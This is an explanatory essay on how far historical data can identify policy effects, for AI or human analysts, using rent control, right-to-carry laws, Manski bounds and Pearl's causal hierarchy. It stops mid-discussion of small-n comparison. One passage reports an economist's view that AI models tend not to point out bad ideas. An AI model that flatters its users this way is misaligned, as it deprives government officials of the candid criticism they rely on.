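# What historical data can and cannot teach an AI about policy effects

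## The policy question and the record an AI learns from

Policy evaluation studies how laws, taxes and public programmes affect the people they reach. Governments seldom run experiments, so most of the evidence is historical. Researchers compare what happened in places that adopted a policy with what happened in places that did not. AI systems now answer policy questions from the same evidence. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text that includes official statistics, newspapers, memoirs and research papers. Recent models can also act as agents that download and analyse data themselves. A government that takes advice from AI needs to know which limits on its answers come from the data, and would apply to any learner, however capable, and which come from current AI systems, and may be removed by better ones.

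### The argument over the White House economists

In October 2026 Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) under President Obama, said that if he had the same job today, he would rely on AI tools over staff economists for much of the daily analysis. The CEA is a White House office of about 35 people that gives the president economic advice. Furman said that if he had to choose between current AI systems and 20 staff members who had PhDs or would go on to get them, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems" (Irwin, 2026, *AI economic research is getting really good*). People would still have to sit in meetings and talk to the press and Congress, but Furman rated properly run AI systems as more factually reliable than any human.

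*Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collects objections from several veterans of economic policy. Jared Bernstein, CEA chair under President Biden, called the work bespoke because officials want to know how a jobs report fits the president's agenda and that day's trip to Iowa. He doubts AI will ever be able to read the room well enough to tell them. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asked where senior economists will come from if nobody hires junior ones. Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, thought senior people benefit because they can now take an idea far without depending on anyone, but she feared that no young experts would replace them as they age. Casey Mulligan, who served on the CEA in President Trump's first term, had built AI tools at two federal offices, which ended up needing more economists because better and quicker research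 raised the demand for it.

In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) regretted an example that had closed off the conversation but stood by his claim that about ten people with AI could do most of what the CEA's 35 people did. He wrote that working out what the council should do in future was a different and more important matter.

The four replies are about tailoring, training and the demand for labour, not causal knowledge, and all of them could be right even if an AI knew the effect of every policy exactly. Furman's claim about reliability does not cover causal knowledge either. A fact-checking agent can confirm last month's unemployment rate but not what the rate would have been under a different law, because no source contains that number.

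Sahm came closer in a later column for Bloomberg Opinion, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 described in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026). Sahm argued that AI models tend not to point out bad ideas, and that stopping bad ideas is the most important part of the CEA's job. Sahm also recalled a project from the Obama years. The president wanted to know why, seven years into a recovery, nearly half of Americans still could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. The staff went through every dataset they could find and had no good answer. Sahm thought AI would have sped up the data work but could not have written a better answer, because nobody had one. For Sahm, the episode showed the value of a team thinking creatively about an open problem. It also shows a limit that applied to the human staff as much as it would have to an AI.

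### Stating the question

The $400 question was about the causes of an outcome. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the statistician Paul Holland (1986) recommended starting with a cause instead. He argued that statistics can contribute most by measuring the effects of causes, because it deals with measurement. Policy advice usually starts this way, with a government that has an action in mind and wants to know the consequences. Even then, the question tends to be too vague to answer when it is first asked.

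"Does rent control work?" is a current example. In June 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts struck a statewide rent control initiative from the ballot, as Schofield and Ferland (2026) reported in *Tenants 'blindsided' by Supreme Judicial Court ruling on rent control measure*, and other places will keep voting on such measures. Among the many studies of rent control, Kholodilin (2024) counted the results for each outcome in *Rent Control*, a report for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. Controlled rents fell in 56 of 65 studies, as lawmakers intended. Rents in uncontrolled housing rose in 14 of 17 studies, the supply of rental housing shrank in 12 of 16, and people moved home less in 25 of 26. The counts come from Kholodilin's peer-reviewed survey, *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research* (2024), so the think tank's politics are a poor reason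 to dismiss them.

Rent control therefore "works" if the outcome is controlled rents and does harm if the outcome is uncontrolled rents or supply. Kholodilin's summary lists reduced mobility among the harms, but a tenants' group would call the same finding protection from displacement. The counts also leave out effect sizes, so a study in which rents fell by 1% counts as much as one in which they fell by 20%.

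An answerable question specifies six things: which policy, compared with what, where, for whom, on which outcome, and by when. *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019) specified all six for one law in San Francisco.

| Part of the question | As Diamond and colleagues set it |
|---|---|
| Which policy | A 1994 ballot measure extending rent control to buildings of up to four units dating from 1979 or earlier; yearly increases could not exceed 60% of inflation |
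| Compared with what | No rent control, as in small apartment buildings dating from 1980 to 1990 |
| Where | San Francisco |
| For whom | Renters living in these buildings in 1994 |
| On which outcome | Still living at the 1994 address |
| By when | Five to ten years after the law changed |

In the comparison group, 18% of renters were still at their old address. Rent control raised that share by 3.5 percentage points, a relative increase of 19.4% (3.5 divided by 18). Both figures are correct, but an adviser who reports only "nearly 20%" may lead listeners to think the law kept 20 of every hundred tenants at their address, when it kept three or four.

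The answer reverses when the outcome is rental supply. Diamond and colleagues estimated that the number of renters living in the affected buildings fell by 15 percentage points relative to 1994, as landlords sold to owner-occupiers or redeveloped. That loss probably meant higher rents for people who came to rent in the city later. The working-paper version estimated a city-wide rise of 5.1%. That estimate required an economic model as well as the comparison of buildings, because old and new buildings share one housing market, so a city-wide rise affects both groups and cancels out of the difference between them.

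Earlier research around Boston covered the repeal of rent control. Diamond and colleagues warn that the effects of repealing rent control are not simply the reverse of the effects of introducing it, because by the time a city repeals it, many landlords have already left the controlled market and the buildings still under control are unusual.

### What nobody can observe

A *policy effect* is the difference between what happened under a policy and what would have happened without it, in the same place and period. In a hypothetical city that caps rent increases, the average rent rises from $2,000 to $2,200 a month over three years. Without the cap, it would have reached $2,300. The policy effect is minus $100 a month, even though rent rose by $200.

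The $2,300 is the *counterfactual*, the outcome under the option the city did not take. Nobody observes it, so an analyst has to estimate it from other data, and the most readily available data may mislead. Suppose the neighbouring city has no cap and its average rent went from $2,000 to $2,050. Using $2,050 as the counterfactual gives an effect of plus $150, which has the wrong sign. The estimate is wrong because the first city was having a hiring boom, which pushed rents up, and the rising rents led the council to pass the cap. The boom is a *confounder*, something that influences both whether a place adopts a policy and the outcome, so that the two move together even if the policy does nothing.

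Holland wrote the definition in symbols. Let *u* be a unit, such as a person, a building or a city. Let Y<sub>t</sub>(u) be its outcome under the policy *t* and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) its outcome under the alternative *c*. The effect of the policy on that unit is

Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u).

For the invented city, the effect is 2,200 − 2,300 = −100. Every policy question needs a comparison, the *c* in the formula, because in Holland's account the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The policy must also be something that could have been different. Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin require this too in their textbook chapter *Causality*, where a causal claim always concerns an action applied to a unit. By this standard, we can ask about the effect of the 1994 measure in San Francisco but not about "the effect of being San Francisco".

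No one can observe both Y<sub>t</sub>(u) and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) for the same unit, so no one can observe the effect. Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Stef van Buuren notes in the textbook section *8.2 Problem of causal inference* that at least half of the information needed for individual effects is always missing. For 10,000 renters there are 20,000 potential outcomes, and even a complete archive holds only 10,000 of them. More computing power or a larger model does not change that number.

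Researchers get around the problem in two ways, and both require an assumption. Holland called one the scientific solution. It assumes that the unit is stable, so that an earlier measurement can stand in for the missing one. Anyone who flicks a switch and credits it with the light is assuming that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. The assumption is safe for a light bulb, but it fails in the invented city, where rents would not have stayed at $2,000 without the cap.

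The other way, Holland's statistical solution, gives up on the single unit and estimates an average. Some units get the policy, others do not, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the average effect:

T = E(Y<sub>t</sub>) − E(Y<sub>c</sub>),

where E stands for the average over the whole population. The estimate is sound only if the units that got the policy resemble those that did not in everything else that matters. In a *randomized trial*, where chance decides who gets the policy, the groups differ only by luck. In San Francisco the construction date decided, and the comparison stands or falls with the claim that tenants in a 1978 building and tenants in a 1982 building would otherwise have fared alike. Holland stressed that assumptions of this sort are usually untestable. A country that adopts a policy nationwide is worse placed still, with one observed outcome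 and no second group inside its borders.

### Three kinds of record

What a language model knows about past policies comes from tables, narratives and reports of studies, and these are unequal as evidence about effects.

*Tables of past outcomes* list rents, jobs, deaths or test scores by place and year. They are exact, and an agent can process more of them in an hour than a research team could in a month. But each row records the outcome only under the policy the place actually had. The San Francisco tables contained decades of addresses, building ages and property sales, but not what each tenant would have done under the other rule.

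*Narratives* are the newspapers, speeches, memoirs and histories that make up much of a model's training text. They contain many causal claims, most of which rest on no comparison. For example, a columnist may blame a law for higher rents only because rents rose after it passed. Narratives are more useful for explaining why a place adopted a policy, which helps identify confounders. When San Francisco adopted rent control in 1979, it exempted new construction to avoid discouraging building, and small owner-occupied buildings because their landlords seemed unlike corporations. In 1994 voters narrowly removed the exemption for small buildings. Without this history, a researcher looking at the tables would have no reason to treat 1979 as a dividing line.

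Reports of studies, including randomized trials, are the only part of the record in which someone has already tried to estimate the counterfactual. A model that has learned from them can report an estimated effect without working it out itself, but it also inherits the gaps in what researchers chose to study and publish. Kholodilin's *Rent control effects through the lens of empirical research*, from DIW Berlin, found that rent control studies in refereed journals covered 18 of almost 200 countries. Its search under-represents work in languages other than English, older studies and unpublished ones.

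AI is now adding to the reports itself. Furman (2026) recounted in *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* that in November 2026 he gave his own system, Paperwright, one sentence about Britain's minimum wage and its effect on jobs, incomes and poverty. Three hours later it had produced a 90-page paper. The podcast's host, Scott Wallsten, asked how anyone will decide which studies to believe once every side in a debate can produce competent-looking ones overnight. Three hundred papers written from one set of tables also contain no more counterfactuals than one paper does, but if a model later trains on all of them, its training data will repeat the same conclusion three hundred times, which can look like replication.

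### Predicting an outcome and predicting a change

People can easily mistake a model's skill at forecasting for knowledge of a policy's effects. Suppose that across many cities like the two invented ones, rents rose by 10% in three years where there was a cap and by 2.5% where there was none. A model that has learned this pattern can correctly predict that rent in a city with a new cap will reach $2,200. A landlord can use that forecast to draw up a budget without knowing how the cap affects rents.

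The council, however, needs to know how much the cap itself changed the rent. The pattern suggests an increase of $150, when the cap actually lowered rent by $100. In Holland's terms, the landlord is asking about association, the average outcome among places that have a cap, while the council is asking about the difference between one place's outcomes with and without a cap. The forecasts also stay accurate only while cities keep adopting caps for the same reasons as before. If the state imposes a cap on every city, including those with no hiring boom, the model will predict a 10% rise in places where rents are barely moving. *Identification* is the problem of whether unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would answer the council's question.

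The same gap appears when somebody grades the AI. Forecasters use two standard measures. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove right. Of 20 statements made with 70% confidence, about 14 should come true, and if only ten do, the forecaster was overconfident. *Coverage* is the share of results that fall inside the forecaster's ranges. If an AI gives 80% ranges for next year's rent in 50 cities, about 40 of the rents should fall inside them, and if only 25 do, the ranges were too narrow.

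Both measures can be applied to forecasts of outcomes once next year's rents are published. A forecast of a policy effect, such as "the cap will lower rents by $100," cannot be checked this way, because the published figures will show rents only under the policy the city chose, not what they would have been otherwise. Grading it requires an independent estimate of the effect, which is why tests of AI forecasts of policy effects rely on randomized trials.

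## Checking whether the record can settle the question

Identification comes after stating a policy question and before estimating the effect. If the available record does not identify the effect, collecting more data of the same kind or giving the data to a more capable analyst will not settle the question.

### Two worlds with the same table

Suppose 100 of 200 countries adopt a policy meant to speed up growth, and ten years later each country has done either well or badly.

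| | Did well | Did badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted the policy | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Did not adopt it | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Adopters did well 40 percentage points more often. Two quite different worlds could have produced these numbers.

In world A, governments adopted the policy for reasons unrelated to their prospects, and it raises a country's chance of doing well from 0.3 to 0.7. In world B, the policy has no effect. Half of the countries, 100 in all, have strong institutions, meaning honest courts and competent officials, and only these countries do well, without exception. Their governments also favor the policy more, so 70 of them adopt it, compared with 30 of the others. The 70 successful adopters and 30 successful non-adopters are therefore all countries with strong institutions, and the table is the same as in world A.

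A country that has not adopted the policy should adopt it in world A, but would waste its money doing so in world B. A learner that receives only the table gets the same input in both worlds, so it has no basis for answering differently. Any single number it gives for the effect will be wrong in at least one of them. This is true whether the learner is a regression, a historian or a language model. A table of 200,000 countries would not help, because more countries only let the learner estimate the shares of 0.7 and 0.3 more precisely, and those shares are the same in both worlds.

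The reasoning in this example can be used as a general check. Before estimating an effect, an analyst can try to describe a believable world in which the policy does nothing and the figures are the same. If there is one, the figures alone do not identify the effect, and the analyst needs a reason to rule that world out. A user can ask an AI system to do the same check, which is missing if the system gives an effect size but no reason to rule out such a world.

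### Measuring the confounder

In world B, the obvious remedy is to find out which countries have strong institutions and compare adopters with non-adopters separately in the strong and weak groups. Among countries with strong institutions, all 70 adopters and all 30 non-adopters did well. Among those with weak institutions, none of the 30 adopters or 70 non-adopters did, so the policy makes no difference in either group.

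The general version is the adjustment formula, one of the tools that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for inferring effects from data and that Pearl (2010) surveys in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(Y | X, z) P(z).

X is the policy, Y the outcome and z a value of the confounder. do(X) means that somebody sets the policy for every country, rather than observing which countries chose it. The formula weights each group's success rate by that group's share of all countries, not by its share of the adopters. In world B, the chance of success if every country adopts is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. The sum is the same if no country adopts, so the effect is zero. In world A, where institutions affect neither adoption nor success, the same calculation gives 0.7 if every country adopts and 0.3 if none does.

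The formula gives the right answer only under three conditions. First, every group must contain both adopters and non-adopters, which an analyst can check by counting. If all the strong countries had adopted the policy, the data would contain no strong non-adopters to compare them with. Second, the variables used for adjustment must not be consequences of the policy. If the policy improves the courts, an analyst who adjusts for the quality of the courts ten years later subtracts part of the effect. An analyst can often check this condition from dates and history. Third, the measured variables must account for everything that influences both adoption and success. No table can confirm this, because a hidden factor could still influence both within each group, as in world B.

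The analyst does not always have to measure the true cause, though. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug raises their survival rate from 70% to 100% but lowers everyone else's from 30% to zero. Nobody can observe the resistance, but doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which in this example occurs only in resistant patients. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive and 32% of untreated ones do, so the drug looks very effective. But only 25% of patients would survive if everyone received it, compared with 40% if nobody did.

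Adjusting for blood pressure recovers the correct figures. Among patients with high blood pressure, who make up 23.75% of the total, survival is 100% with the drug and 70% without. Among the others, it is about 1.6% with the drug and 30.7% without. Weighted by group size, these rates give overall survival of 25% with the drug and 40% without. The adjustment works even though resistance went unrecorded, because the doctors did not know about it either and based their treatment decisions only on blood pressure and chance.

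Governments, like doctors, base their choices on what they see. If an analyst can establish what a government was looking at when it chose a policy, adjusting for that may be enough to estimate the policy's effect. The narratives in a language model's training text can help with this, but they also include reasons given for show, and lawmakers may act on things they never write down.

### What the Causal Hierarchy Theorem proves

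The two worlds are an example of a general result. Bareinboim and colleagues follow Pearl in sorting causal questions into three layers. The first, seeing, includes how often adopters do well. The second, doing, includes how often countries would do well if somebody made them adopt. The third, imagining, includes whether a particular adopter that did well would have done so without adopting.

Under the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, complete knowledge of one layer leaves questions at the layers above it open for almost any causal system. Here "almost any" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution over possible systems has zero probability of being an exception. Between seeing and doing, there are no exceptions. Without assumptions, observed frequencies never determine the results of every possible intervention, a point that *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*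 (2021) also makes.

The proof of that part is constructive. For any system in which some variables depend on others, we can build a second system in which one hidden factor sets all the variables and every observed frequency stays the same. World B is a small example, if we treat institutions and whatever else moved each government as a single hidden factor.

If the variables in the first system are independent, the construction instead adds an effect that never shows in the data. Suppose 50 of 100 adopters do well, and so do 50 of 100 non-adopters. Adoption and success are uncorrelated, but this doesn't prove that the policy has no effect. The 50 unsuccessful non-adopters may be exactly the countries that would have done well with the policy but for some reason never adopt it on their own. In that case, if an international lender made all 200 countries adopt it, 150 would do well instead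 of 100.

Bareinboim and colleagues note that a learner that can represent only the questions of one layer cannot make inferences at a higher one, however much time, memory or data it has.

The theorem implies that causal conclusions require assumptions that come from somewhere other than the observations. Bareinboim and colleagues quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's version, "no causes-in, no causes-out". The theorem does not imply that causal questions are unanswerable from observation. Bareinboim and colleagues expressly reject that reading, and much of their work is about when observations combined with modest assumptions suffice. The theorem also does not make world B likely. If officials had drawn lots to decide which countries adopted, world B would be very hard to believe, and the difference of 0.40 would be a sound estimate. We would rule out world B because we knew about the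 lottery, and the table does not contain that information.

The distinction between doing and imagining also matters for advice. A perfect trial of the drug would show that treating everyone kills more people than treating no one, but not whether the doctors had harmed the patients they chose to treat. In fact, the doctors had chosen well, and overall survival under their practice was 44%, higher than if they had treated everyone or no one. Similarly, a policy can help the places that choose it and hurt those that would adopt it only if forced. A law's effect on the states that passed it may therefore have the opposite sign from its effect if Congress imposed it everywhere.

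### What the table does establish

Data that can't identify an effect can still narrow the range of possible effects. The economist Charles Manski developed a way to calculate *bounds*, the range of effects compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. The first step is to calculate the bounds from the data with no assumptions.

How many of the 200 countries would have done well if all had adopted? Of the adopters, 70 did. For the 100 non-adopters nobody knows, so the total is somewhere between 70 and 170, or a share between 0.35 and 0.85. If no country had adopted, the 30 successful non-adopters would still have done well, and anywhere from none to all of the 100 adopters would have joined them. That gives a share between 0.15 and 0.65. In the notation used for Holland's average effect,

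0.35 ≤ E(Y<sub>t</sub>) ≤ 0.85 and 0.15 ≤ E(Y<sub>c</sub>) ≤ 0.65.

The smallest possible effect is 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 and the largest is 0.85 − 0.15 = +0.70.

Before anyone looked at the table, the effect could have been anything from −1 to +1, so the data have halved the range. For any yes-or-no outcome, the data alone always leave a range that is exactly 1 wide and includes zero, whatever the numbers in the table. Even the sign of an effect therefore has to come partly from an assumption. Each assumption an analyst is willing to defend narrows the range.

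| Assumption | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| None | −0.30 to +0.70 |
| The policy harms no country | 0 to +0.70 |
| With or without the policy, adopters would do at least as well on average as non-adopters | −0.30 to +0.40 |
| Both of the above | 0 to +0.40 |
| Given the same policy, the success rates of the two groups would differ by at most 0.10 | +0.30 to +0.50 |
| Given the same policy, the success rates would be equal | +0.40 |

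The second assumption is that adopters are the better-placed group. It implies that non-adopters would have succeeded at a rate of at most 0.7 with the policy, and adopters at a rate of at least 0.3 without it. The upper bound on E(Y<sub>t</sub>) falls from 0.85 to 0.70 and the lower bound on E(Y<sub>c</sub>) rises from 0.15 to 0.30, so the largest possible effect is 0.40. Combined with the assumption that the policy does no harm, this puts the effect between 0 and 0.40, with world B and world A as the two ends of the range. An analyst who accepts both assumptions, as many would, can rule out many possible effects but still cannot tell whether the policy works.

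The fifth row introduces a tolerance that can be varied. If the two groups' success rates might differ by up to *d*, the effect lies within *d* of 0.40, so the range includes zero only when *d* reaches 0.40. The argument is then about whether adopters could have been that much better placed, which people can test with evidence. Manski has also written about the false certainty that comes from reporting only the last row.

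### The dispute over right-to-carry laws

American right-to-carry laws, also called shall-issue laws, are a real-world example. They let any qualified adult carry a concealed handgun. In 1997 John Lott and David Mustard reported that these laws reduce violent crime, on the theory that criminals fear armed victims. Others expected more crime, because quarrels could turn deadly and guns could be stolen from permit holders. Both mechanisms are plausible, so theory alone can't determine whether the laws raise or lower violent crime.

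By 2005, 34 states had such laws, and there was a large body of research on them. The National Research Council's *Firearms and Violence* (2005), an expert committee's report, concluded that the evidence established neither the sign nor the size of the laws' effect on crime. It reasoned that the results changed with seemingly minor changes to the statistical model, did not hold up when researchers added more recent years, and were imprecise. The committee did not expect existing data and methods to resolve the question. One member, James Q. Wilson, dissented, but only about homicide. The National Academies' *Committee Response to Wilson's Dissent* points out that he agreed with the rest of the committee about other crimes.

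*Right-to-Carry Laws and Violent Crime* (Donohue, Aneja and Weber, 2017, later revised) revisited the question with 14 more years of data and 11 more adopting states. Between 1977 and 2014, violent crime fell by 42.3% in the nine states that never adopted a law and by 4.3% in the 36 that adopted one during the period. This raw comparison is open to the world B objection because the two groups of states differed in many ways, and the estimates changed a good deal as the researchers adjusted for those differences.

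| Method | Estimated effect on violent crime |
|---|---|
| Adjusting only for fixed differences between states and for national trends | +20.2% |
| Adding Donohue and colleagues' choice of other variables | +9.0% |
| Adding Lott and Mustard's variables instead | −1.4%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Lott and Mustard's variables, with 6 demographic measures in place of 36 | +10.0% |
| Comparing each state with a weighted average of others (a synthetic control), ten years on | +13% to +15% |

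Donohue and colleagues criticise Lott and Mustard for leaving out police numbers and imprisonment, but adding both to the model in the fourth row only changes its estimate from 10.03% to 10.05%. Nearly all of the gap between −1.4% and +10.0% comes from the 30 extra demographic measures, many of which move together so closely that the model cannot separate them. Although it made little difference here, adjusting for police numbers may also mean adjusting for a consequence of the laws. States hired more police after passing them, and Donohue and colleagues themselves suggest that the laws may be part of the reason, because armed drivers and stolen guns take up officers' time.

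The 9.0% has a standard error of 2.9 points, so sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 3% to 15%. That range depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that crime in adopting and non-adopting states would have moved in step, after adjustment, if no state had passed a law. Donohue and colleagues tested this assumption on the years before adoption. With their own variables, the adjusted difference between the groups was flat for eight years and began to rise in the year of adoption. With Lott and Mustard's variables, it was already falling during the decade before adoption, which counts heavily against that model. The test is useful, but it covers only the years before adoption, while the assumption is also about what would have happened afterward without the laws, which nobody can observe.

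Spillovers can also bias the comparison between states. Guns stolen in right-to-carry states turn up in states with stricter laws and raise crime there. Because the stricter states are the comparison group, the estimated effect is too small. Similarly, a comparison between old and new buildings misses a city-wide rise in rents because the rise affects both.

In *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?* (2018), Manski and John Pepper bounded the laws' effects by assuming limits on how much crime could vary between places and between years for reasons other than the law. They needed these assumptions because a crime rate has no natural ceiling, so bounds without assumptions are almost uninformative.

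| Violent crimes per 100,000 people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| State P, which passes a law | 500 | 460 |
| State Q, which does not | 480 | 420 |

If P would have stayed at 500 without the law, the effect is −40. If P would have ended at the same level as Q, it is +40. If P would have changed by as much as Q did, P would have ended at 440 and the effect is +20. Researchers have used all three of these exact assumptions, and even the sign of the effect depends on which one is chosen. A weaker assumption is that P's change would have been within some tolerance of Q's. With a tolerance of 30, P would have ended between 410 and 470, so the effect is between −10 and +50. With a tolerance of 10, the effect is between +10 and +30. The sign is settled only if the tolerance is below 20, and an analyst can judge whether that is reasonable by checking how much the two states' changes differed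 in years when neither had a law.

Manski and Pepper applied assumptions of this type to Virginia, Maryland and Illinois. Under the assumptions they thought worth considering, the laws increased some crimes, decreased others, and had effects on others that changed over time. This finding is harder to summarize than a single figure like 9%, but anyone who thinks the tolerances are too tight or too loose can change them and see how the results change.

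The dispute has continued, though the balance has shifted since 2005. In *Do Right to Carry Laws Increase Violent Crime?*, Moody and Marvell called Donohue and colleagues' results fragile and most likely incorrect, and criticised them for weighting states by population and using synthetic controls. Donohue and colleagues defended their estimates in *RTC Laws Increase Violent Crime*. Moody and Marvell have some support on the weighting from Durlauf, Navarro and Rivers. *Model Uncertainty and the Effect of Shall-Issue Right-to-Carry Laws on Crime* found little justification for it, and found that estimates varied substantially from one model to the next. The paper's preferred model nevertheless put violent crime 6.5% higher by the third year after a law.

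The research organisation RAND reviews the whole literature on gun policy. In *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), it announced that there was now supportive evidence, its top rating, that shall-issue laws increase firearm violence. Its final scheduled review, published in January (RAND 2026), draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition.

Since 2013, 29 states have dropped the permit requirement. Parker's *Guns in Public* summarises a July 2026 study of 11 of them, which found about 7% more violent crime in the first year and 12% more assaults with firearms, but no change in assaults without them. The most obvious possible confounder is a general rise in violence, but that should have raised both kinds of assault.

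The longer record, the flat trend before adoption and the agreement among several methods give an adviser today good grounds to say that these laws probably increase violent crime. The size of the increase depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. The effect on murder is still unclear, since the estimate from Donohue and colleagues' preferred model is 0.2%, with a standard error of more than 5 percentage points.

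### Whether greater intelligence escapes the limit

A language model's training text, however, includes reports of experiments, which are knowledge of the second layer. This is consistent with Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem, which requires only that answers about doing draw on some knowledge about doing. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate an expert's recorded experiments. The agents could then run their own experiments to work out causal relationships that had never appeared in their training data. Language models did something similar after seeing a few worked examples in a prompt.

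So learning by prediction can produce a system that knows how to investigate causes. But the agents in these tests got their answers by intervening. A model that advises a legislature on carry laws has no experiment to consult, however well it understands experimental design, because no one has ever assigned such laws to states at random. It can propose a trial, which would be excellent advice for many programmes, such as job training or cash grants. But to test a law that covers a whole state or country this way, a government would have to agree to let chance decide whether to adopt it.

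In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that any agent that keeps making good decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If AI systems are that adaptable, they have causal knowledge, however they acquired it.

The theorem shows that an adaptable agent must have causal knowledge, but not that a given training set is enough to produce either adaptability or causal knowledge. To advise well in both A and B after a lender had made every country adopt the policy, an agent would have to know which world it was in. The table does not contain that information, so no agent trained on the table alone can be adaptable in the theorem's sense. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) quantifies the missing information for a specially constructed family of systems.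 In these systems, a short description of fixed length is enough to answer every question about what an observer would see. Answering every question about interventions takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the number of variables, so a system with twice as many variables needs about four times as many bits. These are worst cases, and real economies may require less information. Still, the result gives one reason why an agent that predicts well may not be competent about interventions.

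Greater intelligence can still help an analyst find better assumptions. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) notes that conclusions about interventions require assumptions beyond those needed to describe associations. A capable system given the table of 200 countries might suspect that institutions affect the results, find a measure of them in another archive, and discover that countries with strong institutions do well with or without the policy. The added data would let it learn something the table alone could not show. How much AI can achieve this way depends on how much relevant evidence lies unused in archives, which nobody has measured.

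*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses what limits the returns to extra intelligence. These limits include a lack of data, the speed at which the outside world moves, and human institutions. Amodei's example of missing data is particle physics, where ingenious people have many theories and too few measurements to choose among them. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles in time, for instance by devising new experiments.

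*AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025) puts more weight on permanent limits. It argues that some events, such as elections and other political developments, depend so much on chance that even an ideal forecaster would do little better than trained people.

That claim is about predicting outcomes, which is a separate problem from identifying a policy's effect. In world A, nobody can predict which adopters will be among the 70 that do well, yet a large randomized trial would precisely estimate the average effect of 0.40. In world B, anyone who knows about institutions can predict every country's outcome perfectly, but a researcher who has only the table cannot tell whether the policy does anything. AI could therefore forecast better than every human, and prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong about elections, without bringing us any closer to knowing what a carry law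 does.

Amodei's list fits policy effects better, especially the speed of the outside world. An AI system can reanalyse forty years of crime data in an afternoon, but it has to wait for states to pass laws and for the effects to appear. Illinois's carry law took effect in 2014, the last year in Donohue and colleagues' data, so too little time had passed for them to estimate its effect by synthetic control. An AI working in 2014 could not have measured the law's effects over ten years either.

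## Comparing a handful of countries

Researchers who study carry laws can compare dozens of states with the same currency, the same federal courts and similar crime statistics. A government considering a national industrial strategy can look at perhaps five or ten countries that have tried something similar, and those countries differ in hundreds of ways. Drawing causal conclusions from so few cases, usually countries, is called *small-n comparison*. Many everyday arguments about policy take this form, such as the claim that other countries should subsidise their exporters because South Korea did so and grew rich.

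### Mill's methods

John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843) sets out the logic of comparing a few cases. The *method of agreement* takes cases with the same outcome and looks for the one factor they share. The *method of difference* compares two otherwise similar cases, only one of which has the outcome, and looks for the one other factor that differs.

| Country | Export subsidies | Land reform | Foreign aid | Fast growth |
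|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| L | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| M | No | Yes | No | No |

K and L both grew fast, and subsidies are the only factor in the table that they share. K and M match on land reform and aid but differ on subsidies and growth. Both methods therefore lead to the conclusion that subsidies caused the growth.

That conclusion needs four strong assumptions, which the sociologist Lieberson lists in *Small N's and big conclusions* (1991): causes always produce their outcomes, there is no measurement error, there is only one cause, and causes do not interact. Lieberson considers these assumptions inappropriate for most social processes, and a small change is enough to invalidate the example.

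Suppose K and L could sell freely in the United States and M could not. Market access would then match growth exactly as the subsidies do, and neither method could separate their effects. The original table gave a clear answer only because it left out market access.

Chance distorts these comparisons just as much. Suppose subsidies raise a country's chance of fast growth from 0.3 to 0.7, a very large effect. The probability that K and L both succeed and M fails is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. About two times in three, at least one country breaks the pattern, and an analyst applying Mill's methods strictly would reject a policy that works. It is also easy to credit a factor that has no effect. If an irrelevant factor is as likely to be present as absent in each country, it has a one in eight chance of matching the growth column. With eight such factors in the table, the chance that at least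 one matches is 66%.

An interaction can make two careful comparisons contradict each other. Suppose subsidies speed up growth only where officials can withdraw them from failing firms. K and M have such officials, so comparing them shows that subsidies work. In two other countries without such officials, growth is slow with or without subsidies, so the same method shows that subsidies have no effect. Neither result holds for countries in general, although each is correct for the pair compared.

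In *Quality Meets Quantity*, Sekhon recommends comparing conditional probabilities instead, such as the success rates of adopters and non-adopters in the table of 200 countries. This allows for chance, but K, L and M are far too few cases to estimate a probability. Both adopters succeeded and the one non-adopter did not.

### More combinations than countries

Lijphart (1971), in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, summed up the problem as "many variables, small number of cases". Eight yes-or-no factors can combine in 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 ways, and the world has about 195 countries. The method of difference compares two countries that match on seven factors and differ on the eighth, the policy. If the factors were independent and each were present in half of all countries, only about 53% of countries would have at least one such match. With twelve factors there are 4,096 combinations,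 and the figure falls to 5%. Real countries cluster, so some have several close matches and others have none.

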